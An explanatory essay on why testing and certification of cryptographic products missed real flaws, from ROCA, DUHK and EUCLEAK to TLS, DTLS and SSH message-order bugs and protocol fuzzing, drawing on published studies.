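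Testing did remove many flaws before products reached government buyers. Galois' *Techniques for Scalable Symbolic Simulation* (2013) quotes NIST's annual report for 2008, according to which 27% of the algorithms and 48% of the modules submitted for testing had security flaws that vendors corrected during the process. These percentages include only the flaws that the laboratories caught. To estimate how many they missed, someone would have to examine a sample of validated products, chosen without regard to any known flaw, by other means.

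## Certified products that were broken, and how common such flaws are

The hash-function flaws were visible from outside, since certain inputs made the software loop, crash or return a wrong digest. Other certified products always gave correct outputs but still exposed secret keys. The main cases are ROCA and DUHK, published in 2017, and EUCLEAK, published in 2024. ROCA and EUCLEAK both concern chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips.

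Besides FIPS 140 validations, such chips often hold certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an accredited laboratory evaluates a product and a public body certifies it. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes it as the most stringent scheme for security devices. The overall grade, EAL, runs from 1 to 7. A separate grade, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and reflects how strong an attacker the product must withstand when the laboratory tries to break it.

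### ROCA: valid keys with too little randomness

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor that product can recover the private key, but factoring it should be infeasible if the primes are random. Finding random primes is slow on a smart card, so Infineon's library offered a faster method called Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the method dates from 2000 and came into use about ten years later, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified it as part of the library. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues described a flaw in Fast Prime in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. They found the library in devices with FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+.

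The library made each prime by adding two numbers. The first was a random multiple of a fixed number M, which was the product of the first 39 primes for the shortest keys and of more primes for longer ones. The second was the remainder when a random power of 65537 was divided by M. Because M was nearly as long as the prime itself, the prime contained little randomness. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness, 37 from the choice of multiple and 62 from the choice of power. So much of each prime was determined by M that a known mathematical method could work out the rest from the public key alone. For a 2048-bit key, the most common length, this took at most about 141 years on one processor core, or about $40,000 of rented computing. A 1024-bit key cost at most $76 to break.

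These keys were all valid. Both numbers were prime, signatures verified, and other companies' software accepted them. A tester looking for repeated primes would almost certainly have found none, even in a billion keys. This is the third gap, a property that isn't visible in the outputs the test compares.

The flaw was nevertheless visible in the public keys when several were compared. Powers of 65537 leave a remainder of either 1 or 10 when divided by 11, so every public key from the library also left one of those remainders. Keys from a sound generator are spread evenly over the remainders 1 to 10, so the chance that ten of them would all leave 1 or 10 is about one in ten million. Nemec and colleagues started from such irregularities in a large collection of keys and worked out the rest without seeing any code. The certifiers did not have the source code either, since Infineon gave them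 the library only in compiled form. Infineon says that nobody found a mathematical weakness during certification.

Nemec and colleagues then searched for the same structure in other collections of keys and devices.

| What they examined | Number examined | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 (55%) |
| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 | 4,414 (100%) |
| Estonian mobile identities | 30,471 | 0 |
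| Laptops with a security chip (TPM) | 41 | 10 (24%) |
| Public keys for PGP email encryption | about 9 million | 2,892 (0.03%) |
| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million | 447 (0.01%) |

More than 100 million website certificates contained only 15 vulnerable keys. The damage was mainly in systems where people had paid for secure hardware. CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, from the researchers' laboratory, counted about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys, and the paper estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. Not all of the keys were practical to break. Of the 2,892 PGP keys, 956 had a length that the method could handle, and most of the others were 4096-bit keys, which it could not break in practice.

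The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017 and disclosed it publicly in October. Infineon informed its customers and worked with the German certification body to develop a replacement library, which then had to be certified. Many cards hold the library in read-only memory, so their owners could not install the replacement. Estonia blocked the vulnerable cards on 3 November and issued new certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), which also reports that officials had seen no sign of identity theft. In a talk on the affair, Ansper (2017) used the heading "Certified is not Secure" to discuss how the flaw had gone undetected.

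Identity cards had failed in this way before. In 2013, Bernstein and others broke 184 keys from Taiwanese cards whose manufacturer advertised stringent certifications. Some of those keys shared a prime, which should never happen when primes are generated randomly. CRoCS attributes the fault to a manufacturing defect in some of the cards. If so, the case is an example of the fifth gap, because the cards people carried differed from the ones a laboratory would have tested.

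### DUHK: the key from the test vectors

Cryptographic software needs random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. For more than two decades, until January 2016, US federal standards approved versions of the ANSI X9.31 generator. It combines the current time with an internal state and encrypts the result under a key that never changes. In 1998 Kelsey and others pointed out that an attacker who knows this key can work out the internal state from a little of the output, because the time is easy to guess. The attacker can then predict later outputs, which may include secret keys. NIST's description of the generator did not specify how to choose the key.

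Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, examined how vendors chose this generator's key. They read the security policies of 288 vendors with validations for the generator. FIPS 140-2 requires vendors to publish these policies, which explain, among other things, how a product manages its keys. Twelve vendors described a fixed key, in a total of 40 product lines, and one of them wrote that it was "Hard-coded in the module". Another 149 described a safe way of choosing the key, and the remaining 127 did not mention it.

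The researchers could obtain the code of only one of these products, version 4 of FortiOS, which runs Fortinet's firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) gateways. FortiOS used the same fixed key that NIST had printed in its test vectors for the generator.

A known-answer test for such a generator has to supply the key, because the correct output depends on it. The test therefore cannot show which key the product uses after sale. Statistical tests would not help either, because the output looks random to anyone without the key. The tests missed the flaw because of the third gap, and so many vendors could make the same mistake and still comply because of the seventh, a flawed standard.

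That does not excuse the laboratories, which had the security policies available. NIST told the researchers that laboratory testing had several problems, including the staff's skills, their workload and a conflict of interest, since vendors pay the laboratories. In response, NIST was moving to automated testing. Automation may well reduce the workload, but Cohney and colleagues note that no black-box test could have detected the flaw.

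The researchers scanned the internet and recovered the generator's state on 23,517 Fortinet devices, about a fifth of those that still used the default certificate. They recovered a VPN connection's secret key on only about a dozen machines, and only for connections they had opened themselves. The evidence on the other eleven vendors is weaker. BeCrypt replied that its fixed key served only for self-tests, and according to Neopost's documents, its key was stored in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would struggle to read it. Threatpost's *DUHK Attack Exposes Gaps in FIPS Certification* described the attack itself as a minor threat, since it depended on several mistakes in very old equipment, and the gaps in certification as more important.

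Fortinet issued a fix in November 2016, a month after the researchers' report. In its advisory, Fortinet (2016) lists versions 4.3.0 to 4.3.18 as vulnerable and notes that later versions use a different generator. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its security policy but could no longer find the source code to check. NIST began to phase out the old generator in 2011 and withdrew its approval in 2016, independently of this research. Between 2008 and 2016, NIST issued 952 certificates for the old generator and 1,073 for its successors.

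### EUCLEAK: a timing leak that 80 evaluations missed

A secure element is a small chip that stores secret keys and is supposed to protect them even from someone who holds the device. The YubiKey 5, a token for logging in to websites, contains a secure element made by Infineon. The token proves its identity with ECDSA, a signature scheme that needs a fresh secret number for every signature. The chip has to invert this number, and in Infineon's library the duration of the steps depended on the number's value. Roche measured those durations by recording the electromagnetic field around the chip and used them to recover the private key.

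The signatures were all correct, so comparing outputs could not have revealed the leak. This is the third gap again, but it only partly explains the failure. Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5. At those levels, the laboratory is expected to look for such leaks.

If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 10% chance of finding the leak, the chance of all of them missing it would have been about 1 in 4,600. This flaw became famous because the evaluations missed it, so we can't infer much from this figure about the average evaluation. Still, it suggests that the 80 evaluations were far from independent. They covered closely related products, and the laboratories may all have been looking for the same known attacks. To Roche's knowledge, nobody had previously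 shown that this way of computing an inverse could leak, although researchers had attacked a variant of it.

Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey and found the same leak in two newer Infineon chips. As far as he knows, every version of the library has this leak. Electronic passports and cryptocurrency wallets also use these chips, but he had not tested any. The attacker needs expensive equipment, considerable skill and a few minutes with the device. Roche's computation afterwards took about 24 hours. NinjaLab, Roche's company, therefore advised people to keep using their tokens, since logging in without one exposes them to phishing, which is much more common.

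Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in new firmware in May 2024. Yubico's advisory also covered several other products, including the YubiHSM 2, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*. Infineon wrote a patch for the library.

### Correct code for a weak algorithm

Dual EC DRBG, another random-number generator that NIST standardised, uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. According to Cohney and colleagues, Brown noted in 2006 that its security proof assumed one of these points was random. Shumow and Ferguson then showed that whoever chose the points could keep a secret number that links them. Anyone with this number needs only 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it will produce next.

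In 2013 the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had subverted the standard. Nobody has published the document that names Dual EC, and Cohney and colleagues see no way to verify the allegation. The generator was dangerous whether or not the allegation was true. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted malicious points in its VPN devices' software, which probably allowed an eavesdropper to decrypt the traffic. NIST removed the generator from its standard the same year.

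This is the seventh gap, as with the short DES key. A correct implementation passes every test vector. Replacing the original points with new, randomly chosen ones would make it safer, but it would then fail any vector computed with the original points. Juniper's case also involves the fifth gap, because its customers were running code that the company had not meant to ship.

A standard can also be weak without anyone intending it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, but named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards, adopted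 to resist future quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

If any validated products use the algorithms in question, their certificates remain accurate, because the code still computes what the standard requires. But buyers cannot tell which products these are until someone names the algorithms. Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, named both targets: a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use.

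### What surveys of vulnerabilities count

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), Blessing, Specter and Weitzner collected 312 vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries. Only 27.2% of them, about 85, were cryptographic, so most were of a kind that test vectors for ciphers and signatures are not designed to find. The mean exploitable lifetime for 201 of the vulnerabilities was 5.13 years. This probably underestimates the mean for all flaws, because it leaves out those that nobody has found yet.

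Many failures occur outside the libraries. *Cryptography Vulnerabilities on HackerOne* (Hazhirpasand and Ghafari, 2021) cites an earlier study by Lazar and others in which 83% of cryptographic bugs came from applications that misused a library and 17% from the libraries themselves. Among 9,311 public reports on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, Hazhirpasand and Ghafari found 173 about cryptography with enough detail to analyse. The largest group, 58 reports, concerned attacks on TLS and its predecessor SSL, and another 25 concerned weak default settings.

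Some of those reports describe software that worked as its standard specified. Thirteen were about POODLE, an attack on the old protocol SSL 3.0, and seven were about Sweet32, which exploits the short blocks of older ciphers. The usual remedy is to switch off the protocol or cipher. These counts are a poor guide to how common each flaw is, because companies choose which reports to disclose and the counts may partly reflect how easily bounty hunters can spot an outdated setting.

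Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) tested finished products in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*. Companies install these appliances to inspect encrypted web traffic for malware or leaked documents. The appliance decrypts each connection, inspects the contents and re-encrypts them before passing them on. The employee's browser therefore receives only the appliance's certificate and relies on the appliance to check the real website's certificate.

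The researchers tested thirteen appliances in their default configuration between July 2017 and March 2018, using tests that included 32 of certificate checking. Four appliances did not check certificates at all, so an attacker could impersonate any website to everyone in the company. One of the four still did not check them after the researchers turned checking on. Eleven appliances accepted certificates signed with MD5, a hash function broken years before. Three came with a private key already installed, similar to the fixed keys in the DUHK case, and the documentation for one appliance wrongly stated that it generated a new key during installation.

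An appliance can have all of these faults even if its library computes every hash and signature correctly, which is another example of the fifth gap. Thirteen products are too few for precise percentages, and administrators can make the default settings more or less secure. But four failures out of thirteen on such a basic check suggest that the problem was not rare.

### Whether certified products fare better

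None of these studies compares certified products with similar uncertified ones. Cohney and colleagues come closest to measuring a failure rate for validated products, because they examined every vendor on a public list. Of the 161 vendors that explained how they chose the generator's key, 12 (about 7%) described a fixed one. That is a high rate for a mistake that experts had warned about since 1998, but it covers only one mistake and is based mostly on documents rather than code.

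A comparable count for uncertified products would be hard to obtain. The researchers found the twelve vendors because FIPS 140-2 required them to describe their keys publicly. A vendor that makes the same mistake without seeking validation publishes no such description. Certification therefore makes some flaws easier to find, which can make certified products look less secure than uncertified ones.

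Researchers also choose their targets. Roche says his company became interested in login tokens because they promise high security and can easily fall into an attacker's hands. A flaw in a certified chip attracts more attention than the same flaw in a cheap gadget, so the published cases probably include too many certified products. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because closed products get less scrutiny than open-source libraries. Roche could attack the YubiKey only after using a programmable smart card with a similar chip to understand Infineon's code.

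Ordinary software did better than certified hardware in the case of ROCA. Keys generated by OpenSSL did not have the flaw. Yubico recommended that its customers generate keys outside the token and import them, so that they would have a backup, and those who did so were not affected. OpenSSL is not necessarily safer overall, because it had the squaring fault described earlier and a key on an ordinary computer is easier to steal.

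Differences between vendors also make it harder to tell whether certification itself makes products safer. Certification is slow and expensive, so the companies that seek it may have larger budgets and more experienced engineers than those that don't. Their products could be safer even if the evaluations found no flaws.

The result also depends on whether one counts flaws or failed evaluations. EUCLEAK was one flaw in one library, but it went undetected in about 80 evaluations. Counting flaws is more useful for judging how often programmers make such mistakes, while the number of failed evaluations matters more to buyers, who relied on the resulting certificates for many different products.

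Certification can lag behind repairs, as it does under FIPS 140. When Roche published his findings in September 2024, Infineon's patch had not, to his knowledge, passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

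## TLS libraries that accepted messages in the wrong order

By 2015, the widely used TLS libraries had connected to each other's clients and servers for years and passed their developers' own tests. They had this record instead of official certificates like those of the chips and modules in the last section. The tests had no complete standard to check against, because the TLS standard gives a sequence of messages for each way of setting up a connection, and later documents add more, but it does not combine them into a single state machine. Each library's programmers had to work out for themselves which message could come next when the library supported many sequences at once.

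In 2015 two research groups sent TLS libraries messages in the wrong order. Several of the libraries completed a connection without checking who was at the other end.

### How two correct sequences combine into a faulty one

*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) explains the mistake with two invented modes of TLS. In one mode, the client sends a hello message, receives message A and then message B, and finishes. In the other, it receives C and then D. A programmer who has working code for the first mode may extend it to accept A or C, followed by B or D. The new code handles both modes correctly, but it also accepts A followed by D, which belongs to neither.

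Suppose C carries the server's signature, and the code that handles D relies on the client having already checked it. A client that receives A and then D never checks a signature.

Interoperability tests can't reveal that a TLS library accepts messages in the wrong order, because honest servers send them in the right order. Normal use doesn't reveal it either. Users complain when a library is too strict and some connections fail, but a library that is too lenient still connects to everything. *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (de Ruiter and Poll, 2015) suggests that some of the leniency comes from an old maxim of internet engineering, that programmers should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept.

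Programmers also had a reason to think leniency about message order was harmless, because the checksum in the finished message, at the end of the handshake, should expose any message an attacker has added or removed. But the checksum depends on keys that the earlier messages were supposed to establish, and those keys may be worthless if the attacker can get the client to skip those messages.

### Skip, hop and repeat

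To test real libraries, Beurdouche and colleagues first wrote the missing state machine, based on a close reading of the standards. They then used three rules to generate sequences of messages that were valid up to the last one.

- Skip: leave out a required message and send the one after it.
- Hop: begin in one mode and continue with a message from another.
- Repeat: send an earlier message again where it doesn't belong.

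A correct library accepts every message before the last, then sends an alert and closes the connection. If a library replied differently or waited for more messages, the researchers read its source code to find out why. They also tried random sequences, but those results took longer to interpret.

An ordinary TLS library is poorly suited to these tests because it does not send messages out of order. The researchers built their own, FlexTLS, on top of miTLS, a library whose developers had proved that it follows its state machine. FlexTLS fills in plausible values when a message depends on an earlier one that never arrived. All the tests used TLS 1.0 and two common kinds of key exchange, which most of the libraries supported.

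| Library | Side tested | Invalid sequences tried | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | client | 83 | 3 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | server | 94 | 6 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.9 | client | 83 | 0 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.9 | server | 94 | 2 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | client | 83 | 3 |
| NSS 3.17 (Mozilla) | client | 83 | 9 |
| Java 1.8.0_25 | client | 71 | 6 |
| Java 1.8.0_25 | server | 94 | 46 |
| Mono 3.10.0 | client | 35 | 32 |
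| Mono 3.10.0 | server | 38 | 34 |
| CyaSSL 3.2.0 | client | 41 | 19 |
| CyaSSL 3.2.0 | server | 47 | 20 |

The eighth library, miTLS, accepted no messages in the wrong order. The researchers found serious flaws in six of the eight libraries, all except miTLS and GnuTLS, and turned them into ten working attacks. Eight of the attacks let the attacker impersonate a client or a server. This failure rate is better evidence than most of the cases so far because the researchers ran much the same tests on most of the mainstream open-source libraries and reported both good and bad results.

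The last column counts sequences, and a single programming mistake can make a library accept many of them. The Java server numbered each message type and checked that the numbers went up. In the 2015 draft of the study, Beurdouche and colleagues trace the server's failures to that check, which joined two conditions with "and" instead of "or". As a result, a client could repeat some messages and leave out others.

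The number of invalid sequences a client accepts is a poor measure of the danger to its users. Apple's client rejected 80 of 83, but one of the mistakes that made it accept the other three exposed Safari users to the FREAK attack described below.

### Connections without authentication

In the versions of TLS tested, each side also sends a short message announcing that it will encrypt everything from then on. The standard does not count this as a handshake message, so the final checksum leaves it out and cannot reveal that a library accepted it at the wrong moment. Java, Mono and CyaSSL all allowed the other side to omit the message.

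Java and CyaSSL clients also let a server omit the signed key exchange. Together, the two mistakes let an attacker on the network impersonate a bank or a shop. The attacker could present the site's real certificate, which anyone can download, then skip the signature and the switch to encryption and go straight to the finished message. The client checked that message's checksum with a secret it had never set. Examining the certificate would not have revealed the attack, because the certificate was genuine. The client then sent its data unencrypted to the attacker while treating the connection as secure.

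A similar flaw affected servers that identify their users by certificate. Mono and CyaSSL servers accepted a user's certificate without the required signature, so an attacker who had a copy of the certificate could log in as that user. OpenSSL had the same flaw, but only with a rarely used type of certificate.

Some modes of TLS use a fresh key for every connection, so that someone who later steals the server's permanent key still can't decrypt old traffic. NSS and OpenSSL clients allowed an attacker to remove the message that contained the fresh key, and then used the permanent key instead. The final checksum detected the change, but some browsers had already sent passwords or cookies by then, because they saved time by sending data before the handshake was complete.

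### FREAK

Before 2000, US law restricted the export of strong cryptography, so TLS 1.0 included "export" modes with deliberately weak RSA keys of at most 512 bits. Researchers first factored a key of that size in 1999. TLS 1.1 dropped the export modes, and browsers stopped offering them, but the code stayed in the libraries.

In the ordinary RSA mode, the client encrypts a secret with the public key in the server's certificate, and the server sends no other key. In the export mode, the server sends a weak temporary key in an extra message. OpenSSL, SecureTransport and Mono clients accepted this extra message even when they had asked for the ordinary mode, and replaced the strong key with the weak one. This is an example of the hop rule. An attacker between the client and the server could obtain a weak key signed by the real server and pass it to the client. Once the attacker had factored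 that key, nothing else in the handshake, including the checksum, offered any protection.

The attack needed a server that still supported the export mode. Another team scanned the internet and found that more than 25% of servers offering encrypted web pages did. Factoring a key took hours on rented computers, but many servers used the same temporary key for days. Microsoft's and IBM's libraries also had the flaw. Most mobile and desktop browsers were vulnerable.

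All these client and server mistakes are examples of the second gap, an invalid message order that nobody had tried. FREAK also involves the seventh gap, a flawed standard, because TLS 1.0 allowed servers to offer 512-bit keys.

### Learning a state machine from outside

De Ruiter and Poll worked out each library's state machine from its replies, without writing a reference state machine, and then looked for anything that should not be there. They called the method protocol state fuzzing, after fuzzing, automated testing with large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs. In their tests, each message was well formed and only the order was unexpected.

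The learning program starts with a list of messages, usually eight kinds for a server, and a command that resets the library. It sends short sequences of messages and records the replies. If two sequences leave the library responding the same way to everything that follows, the program treats them as leading to the same state. It uses these states to build a model that predicts the reply to any sequence, including those it hasn't tried. It then tests the predictions and adds a state to the model each time it finds a wrong one. It stops when it finds no more wrong predictions.

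This takes far fewer tests than trying every sequence. There are about 19 million sequences of up to eight messages drawn from eight kinds. For one version of GnuTLS, the program built a seven-state model in nine minutes, using 1,803 queries. Part of the reduction came from an improvement by de Ruiter and Poll, which stops the program from extending a sequence once the library has closed the connection.

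The researchers set the search to allow for two more states than the program had found, so the seven-state model is guaranteed to be correct only if the real state machine has at most nine states. The search would miss a backdoor that opens after the same message has arrived a hundred times. It would also miss mistakes in reading the contents of a message, such as Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that leaked a server's memory.

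The researchers examined nine implementations and found new security flaws in three.

- In GnuTLS, a "heartbeat" message, which normally just keeps a connection alive, erased the record of the handshake so far. The final checksum then covered only what came afterwards. An attacker would have had to erase the record on both sides at the same moment, which is difficult.
- The Java server accepted unencrypted data from a client that had skipped the switch to encryption. Beurdouche and colleagues found this flaw independently.
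- OpenSSL could end up using the same keys in both directions after an extra message.

Each library had a different state machine. The one for RSA BSAFE for Java had six states and a single route to exchanging data, and de Ruiter and Poll considered it a good example for the others. OpenSSL's state machine shrank from 16 states to 11, 10 and then 7 over four versions.

Each group could find only flaws involving messages its tool could send. FlexTLS did not support heartbeats, so the skip, hop and repeat tests could not have exposed the GnuTLS flaw. De Ruiter and Poll's tool did not support the export modes that FREAK depends on.

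Learning a model from outside also works on closed-source software. *Identification of Bugs and Vulnerabilities in TLS Implementation for Windows Operating System* (Yadav and Sadhukhan, 2019) applied this method to Microsoft's TLS library and found unwanted transitions in most of the versions it modelled, with fewer in newer ones. Many of these transitions left open a connection that the library should have closed, which an attacker might use to exhaust a server's resources.

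### The same mistakes in DTLS

DTLS is a version of TLS for video calls, small connected devices and other uses where packets may be lost or arrive out of order. A DTLS library can't simply reject every message that arrives early, so its state machine is harder to write. Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues learned models of thirteen DTLS implementations and found four serious vulnerabilities (*Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing*, 2020). The models had 25 states on average, compared with nine in the earlier work on TLS, and the worst flaws were in the libraries with the largest models.

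The most serious flaw was again in Java. A server that required client certificates could complete the handshake with a client that sent none. It could also accept somebody else's certificate without the signature proving ownership, and the application could not detect this second case. The library stored messages that arrived early and, at the end, checked that some of the necessary ones had arrived, but it did not check for the certificate or the signature.

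Ordinary TLS connections had the same flaw, including those on websites where people log in with smart cards. It affected Java versions 11, 12 and 13 but no earlier ones. Oracle had fixed the 2015 flaws in January of that year. This one entered the library later, after researchers had published both the danger and a way to test for it. The skip rule generates the kind of message sequences that exploit this flaw, so running the 2015 tests on version 11 would probably have revealed it. Oracle released a fix in January 2020.

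*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) groups this flaw with those of 2015 because attackers could exploit all of them without malware or memory corruption, by combining legitimate steps in a way the protocol's designers never intended.

The researchers found the flaw using an incomplete model of Java's state machine, which the program was still learning after two days of tests. An incomplete model is enough to find a flaw, since anyone can confirm it on the real library, but it is weak evidence that no others exist. Testing only servers that do not require client certificates would have missed several of the Java bugs.

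Scandium, a library for connected devices, had no state machine to check the order of messages. After the researchers' report, its developers added one, which fixed every bug the study had found in the library and cut the largest model from 45 states to 17.

People had been looking for flaws in these models by eye. In 2023, Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues automated this step in *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations*. They wrote a catalogue of forbidden patterns, such as finishing a handshake before the switch to encryption. A program searched each learned model for message sequences that matched a pattern, then tried them on the real library to rule out false alarms.

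The program found all 22 flaws that people had already identified in DTLS servers. It also found seven more in the same versions, including two of a type that the researchers had described in one library but overlooked in another. In DTLS clients, which nobody had examined in this way before, it found two vulnerabilities and 64 lesser bugs. One model of an OpenSSL client had over 350 states, too many to check reliably by eye. The program reports only the patterns that someone has thought to include in its catalogue.

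### SSH and QUIC

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers and run commands. The protocol allows either side to send optional messages during the handshake, including some that the other side ignores. In 2024 researchers showed that an attacker could insert such a message to throw off the message count, then delete a later message without detection. Developers of SSH software responded to this attack, called Terrapin, with a stricter rule. When both sides support it, each must end the connection if it receives a message that the handshake does not need.

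In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested ten servers that supported the new strict key exchange rule and found that seven broke it. Some had an incomplete list of forbidden messages, some applied the rule to one type of key exchange but not another, and some stopped applying it too early.

Earlier studies of SSH used at most 21 kinds of message and left out the optional ones, because they allow handshakes of any length. The new rule made the full set manageable, since any extra message should end the connection. Bäumer and colleagues used 94 kinds, including messages that only a server should send and some that no standard defines. They inserted up to two extra messages at every possible point in the normal four-message handshake. One extra message can go in any of five places, which gives 5 × 94 = 470 sequences. Two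 extra messages give 15 × 94² = 132,540. Including the normal handshake, the total is 133,011.

Two of the seven servers had critical flaws. The Erlang server, written for a platform common in telecommunications equipment, accepted commands during the handshake and ran them before the user had logged in. The flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. The researchers found only 169 such servers directly reachable on the internet, but Cisco and NetApp published lists of affected products. In the other, Tectia SSH, an attacker with an account on the server could log another user in to the attacker's account and read what that user typed.

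Most implementers got the new security rule wrong, even though its designers had published exactly what it forbade. Bäumer and colleagues explain that normal testing did not help because a server that breaks the rule still works with clients that follow it, since those clients never send the forbidden messages. Most of the developers also had trouble checking their own patches, because their software could not produce a connection that broke the rule and so could not run a negative test.

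A checksum of the whole handshake, such as the one in TLS, would help against an attacker who tampers with other people's messages. It would not have prevented the Erlang flaw, because there the attacker is the client and can compute a correct checksum for whatever it sends.

QUIC, the encrypted transport protocol used by HTTP/3, has many independent implementations and a specification of about 80,000 words. In *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations*, Ang, Pope and colleagues (2025) compared the implementations with each other instead of writing a reference state machine. They learned 186 models of 19 implementations and examined the points where two models disagreed. They found 55 errors this way, five of which received official vulnerability identifiers. The method can't detect a mistake that all the implementations share, a weakness also seen in the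 SHA-3 competition.

One disagreement came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to manage connections and left servers open to an easy denial-of-service attack. This is the seventh gap, and testing a single implementation against the text could not have settled which reading was right. The researchers proposed an amendment to the specification.

### A new state machine for OpenSSL

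By 2015, OpenSSL's state machine had been growing for 17 years. Its functions shared a data structure with about 100 changeable fields, and it was hard to tell from the code which message sequences were allowed. Beurdouche and colleagues wrote a replacement with about 500 lines of code for the state machine and 250 for reading messages. In the replacement, a single function checks every incoming and outgoing message against a short record of the connection so far.

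They tested it by running it as a monitor beside the old code. In ordinary interoperability tests, it had to accept every valid sequence. At first it rejected some, which exposed some early bugs. It also had to flag all the invalid sequences from the skip, hop and repeat rules, and it did.

The researchers then described the allowed sequences in 460 lines of formal logic and used a verification tool, Frama-C, to prove that the code accepts no others. The proof also covers memory safety, which means the code never reads or writes outside its own memory. It needed 900 lines of hints from the researchers and took half an hour to run. They used a second tool to prove that two different connection states can never produce the same record of messages, which matters because the final checksum covers only the messages.

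A proof of this kind covers every sequence, including a message repeated a hundred times, so it guarantees much more than the learning program can. But it applies to only a small part of the library, leaving out the cryptography and most of the code that processes messages. It also assumes that the rest of OpenSSL does not interfere with the state machine's memory. The researchers did not prove that a connection keeps data secret or unaltered. The 460 lines could also misdescribe the standard, in which case the proof would show only that the code follows the wrong rules.

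OpenSSL's developers rewrote the state machine from scratch for version 1.1.0 without waiting for a proof of the whole library. They did so partly because of this study, and they aimed to make the state machine simpler and stricter. The new state machine is separate from the verified one, and it still had mistakes. The 2023 study found nine bugs in the DTLS client of a later version, 1.1.1k, some of them only in handshakes that renew an existing connection. None of the nine was among the two client vulnerabilities the study reported.

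### Was conformance testing at fault?

One could object that the researchers found these flaws by conformance testing. The skip, hop and repeat tests are a fixed set that checks whether a library does what the standard requires, and the 2015 draft describes them as tests "for conformance". De Ruiter and Poll call their method partly a form of negative testing, and the learning program checks its predictions with conformance-testing algorithms. If fewer than 200 sequences per library could expose flaws that had lasted for years, the earlier test suites had missed them by being too narrow.

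This is largely right. A test suite that included these sequences would have caught most of the serious TLS flaws above before release, and running them takes few resources. The second gap therefore seems easier to narrow than the third, where the tests record the wrong thing.

The objection has limits because someone must first decide what the correct behavior is, and the TLS standard did not fully specify it. Beurdouche and colleagues had to construct a state machine from the standard, and de Ruiter and Poll concluded that there was no single correct one. Someone must also build a test client or server that deliberately breaks the protocol, which takes a lot of work when the protocol uses cryptography. This is easier for TLS now than it was in 2015. TLS-Attacker, an open-source tool, can send messages in any order, and several TLS library projects run it as part of their regular builds.

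Wider test suites also check only a sample of possible behaviour. Beurdouche and colleagues say their own tests are incomplete, and GnuTLS did well on them one version after a release that contained the heartbeat flaw. A good result applies only to the version tested, as Java 11 showed. De Ruiter and Poll wanted the designers of security protocols to publish an official state machine with each standard, and argued that every such protocol should have a test harness anyone can use.

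## Fuzzing and test suites built from known attacks

The message-order tests in the last section mostly sent well-formed messages and changed only their order. Many other flaws involve a message's contents, such as mishandling a stated length that doesn't match the data. Testers look for these flaws by running fuzzers, which generate large numbers of unexpected inputs, or by running a fixed suite of inputs based on published attacks.

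### How a fuzzer notices a failure

A fuzzer needs a way to produce inputs and a way to recognise a wrong response. The simplest inputs are random. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to standard Unix programs, and between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. Random input works less well against a security protocol, because the software rejects almost all of it at the first check. If a message must begin with four particular bytes, only about one random input in four billion passes that check.

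Grammar-based fuzzers start from a description of the message format and break a few of its rules at a time, so the rest of the message still follows the format. Many newer fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new code and change them further.

The PROTOS project at the University of Oulu in Finland built its test suites from grammars. Its best-known suite, from 2002, was for SNMP, a protocol for monitoring routers, printers and other network equipment. It contained tens of thousands of messages with faults such as overlong fields and false lengths. After a faulty message, the tester could send a valid one to see whether the device still answered. The devices already worked with other vendors' management software, yet many crashed or restarted, and some of the faults could have let an attacker take control. The CERT Coordination Center,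 which handled the disclosure, published an advisory covering products from many vendors. These failures are cases of the second gap, invalid input that nobody had tried. SNMP and TLS certificates encode data in much the same way, so similar mistakes were likely in cryptographic libraries.

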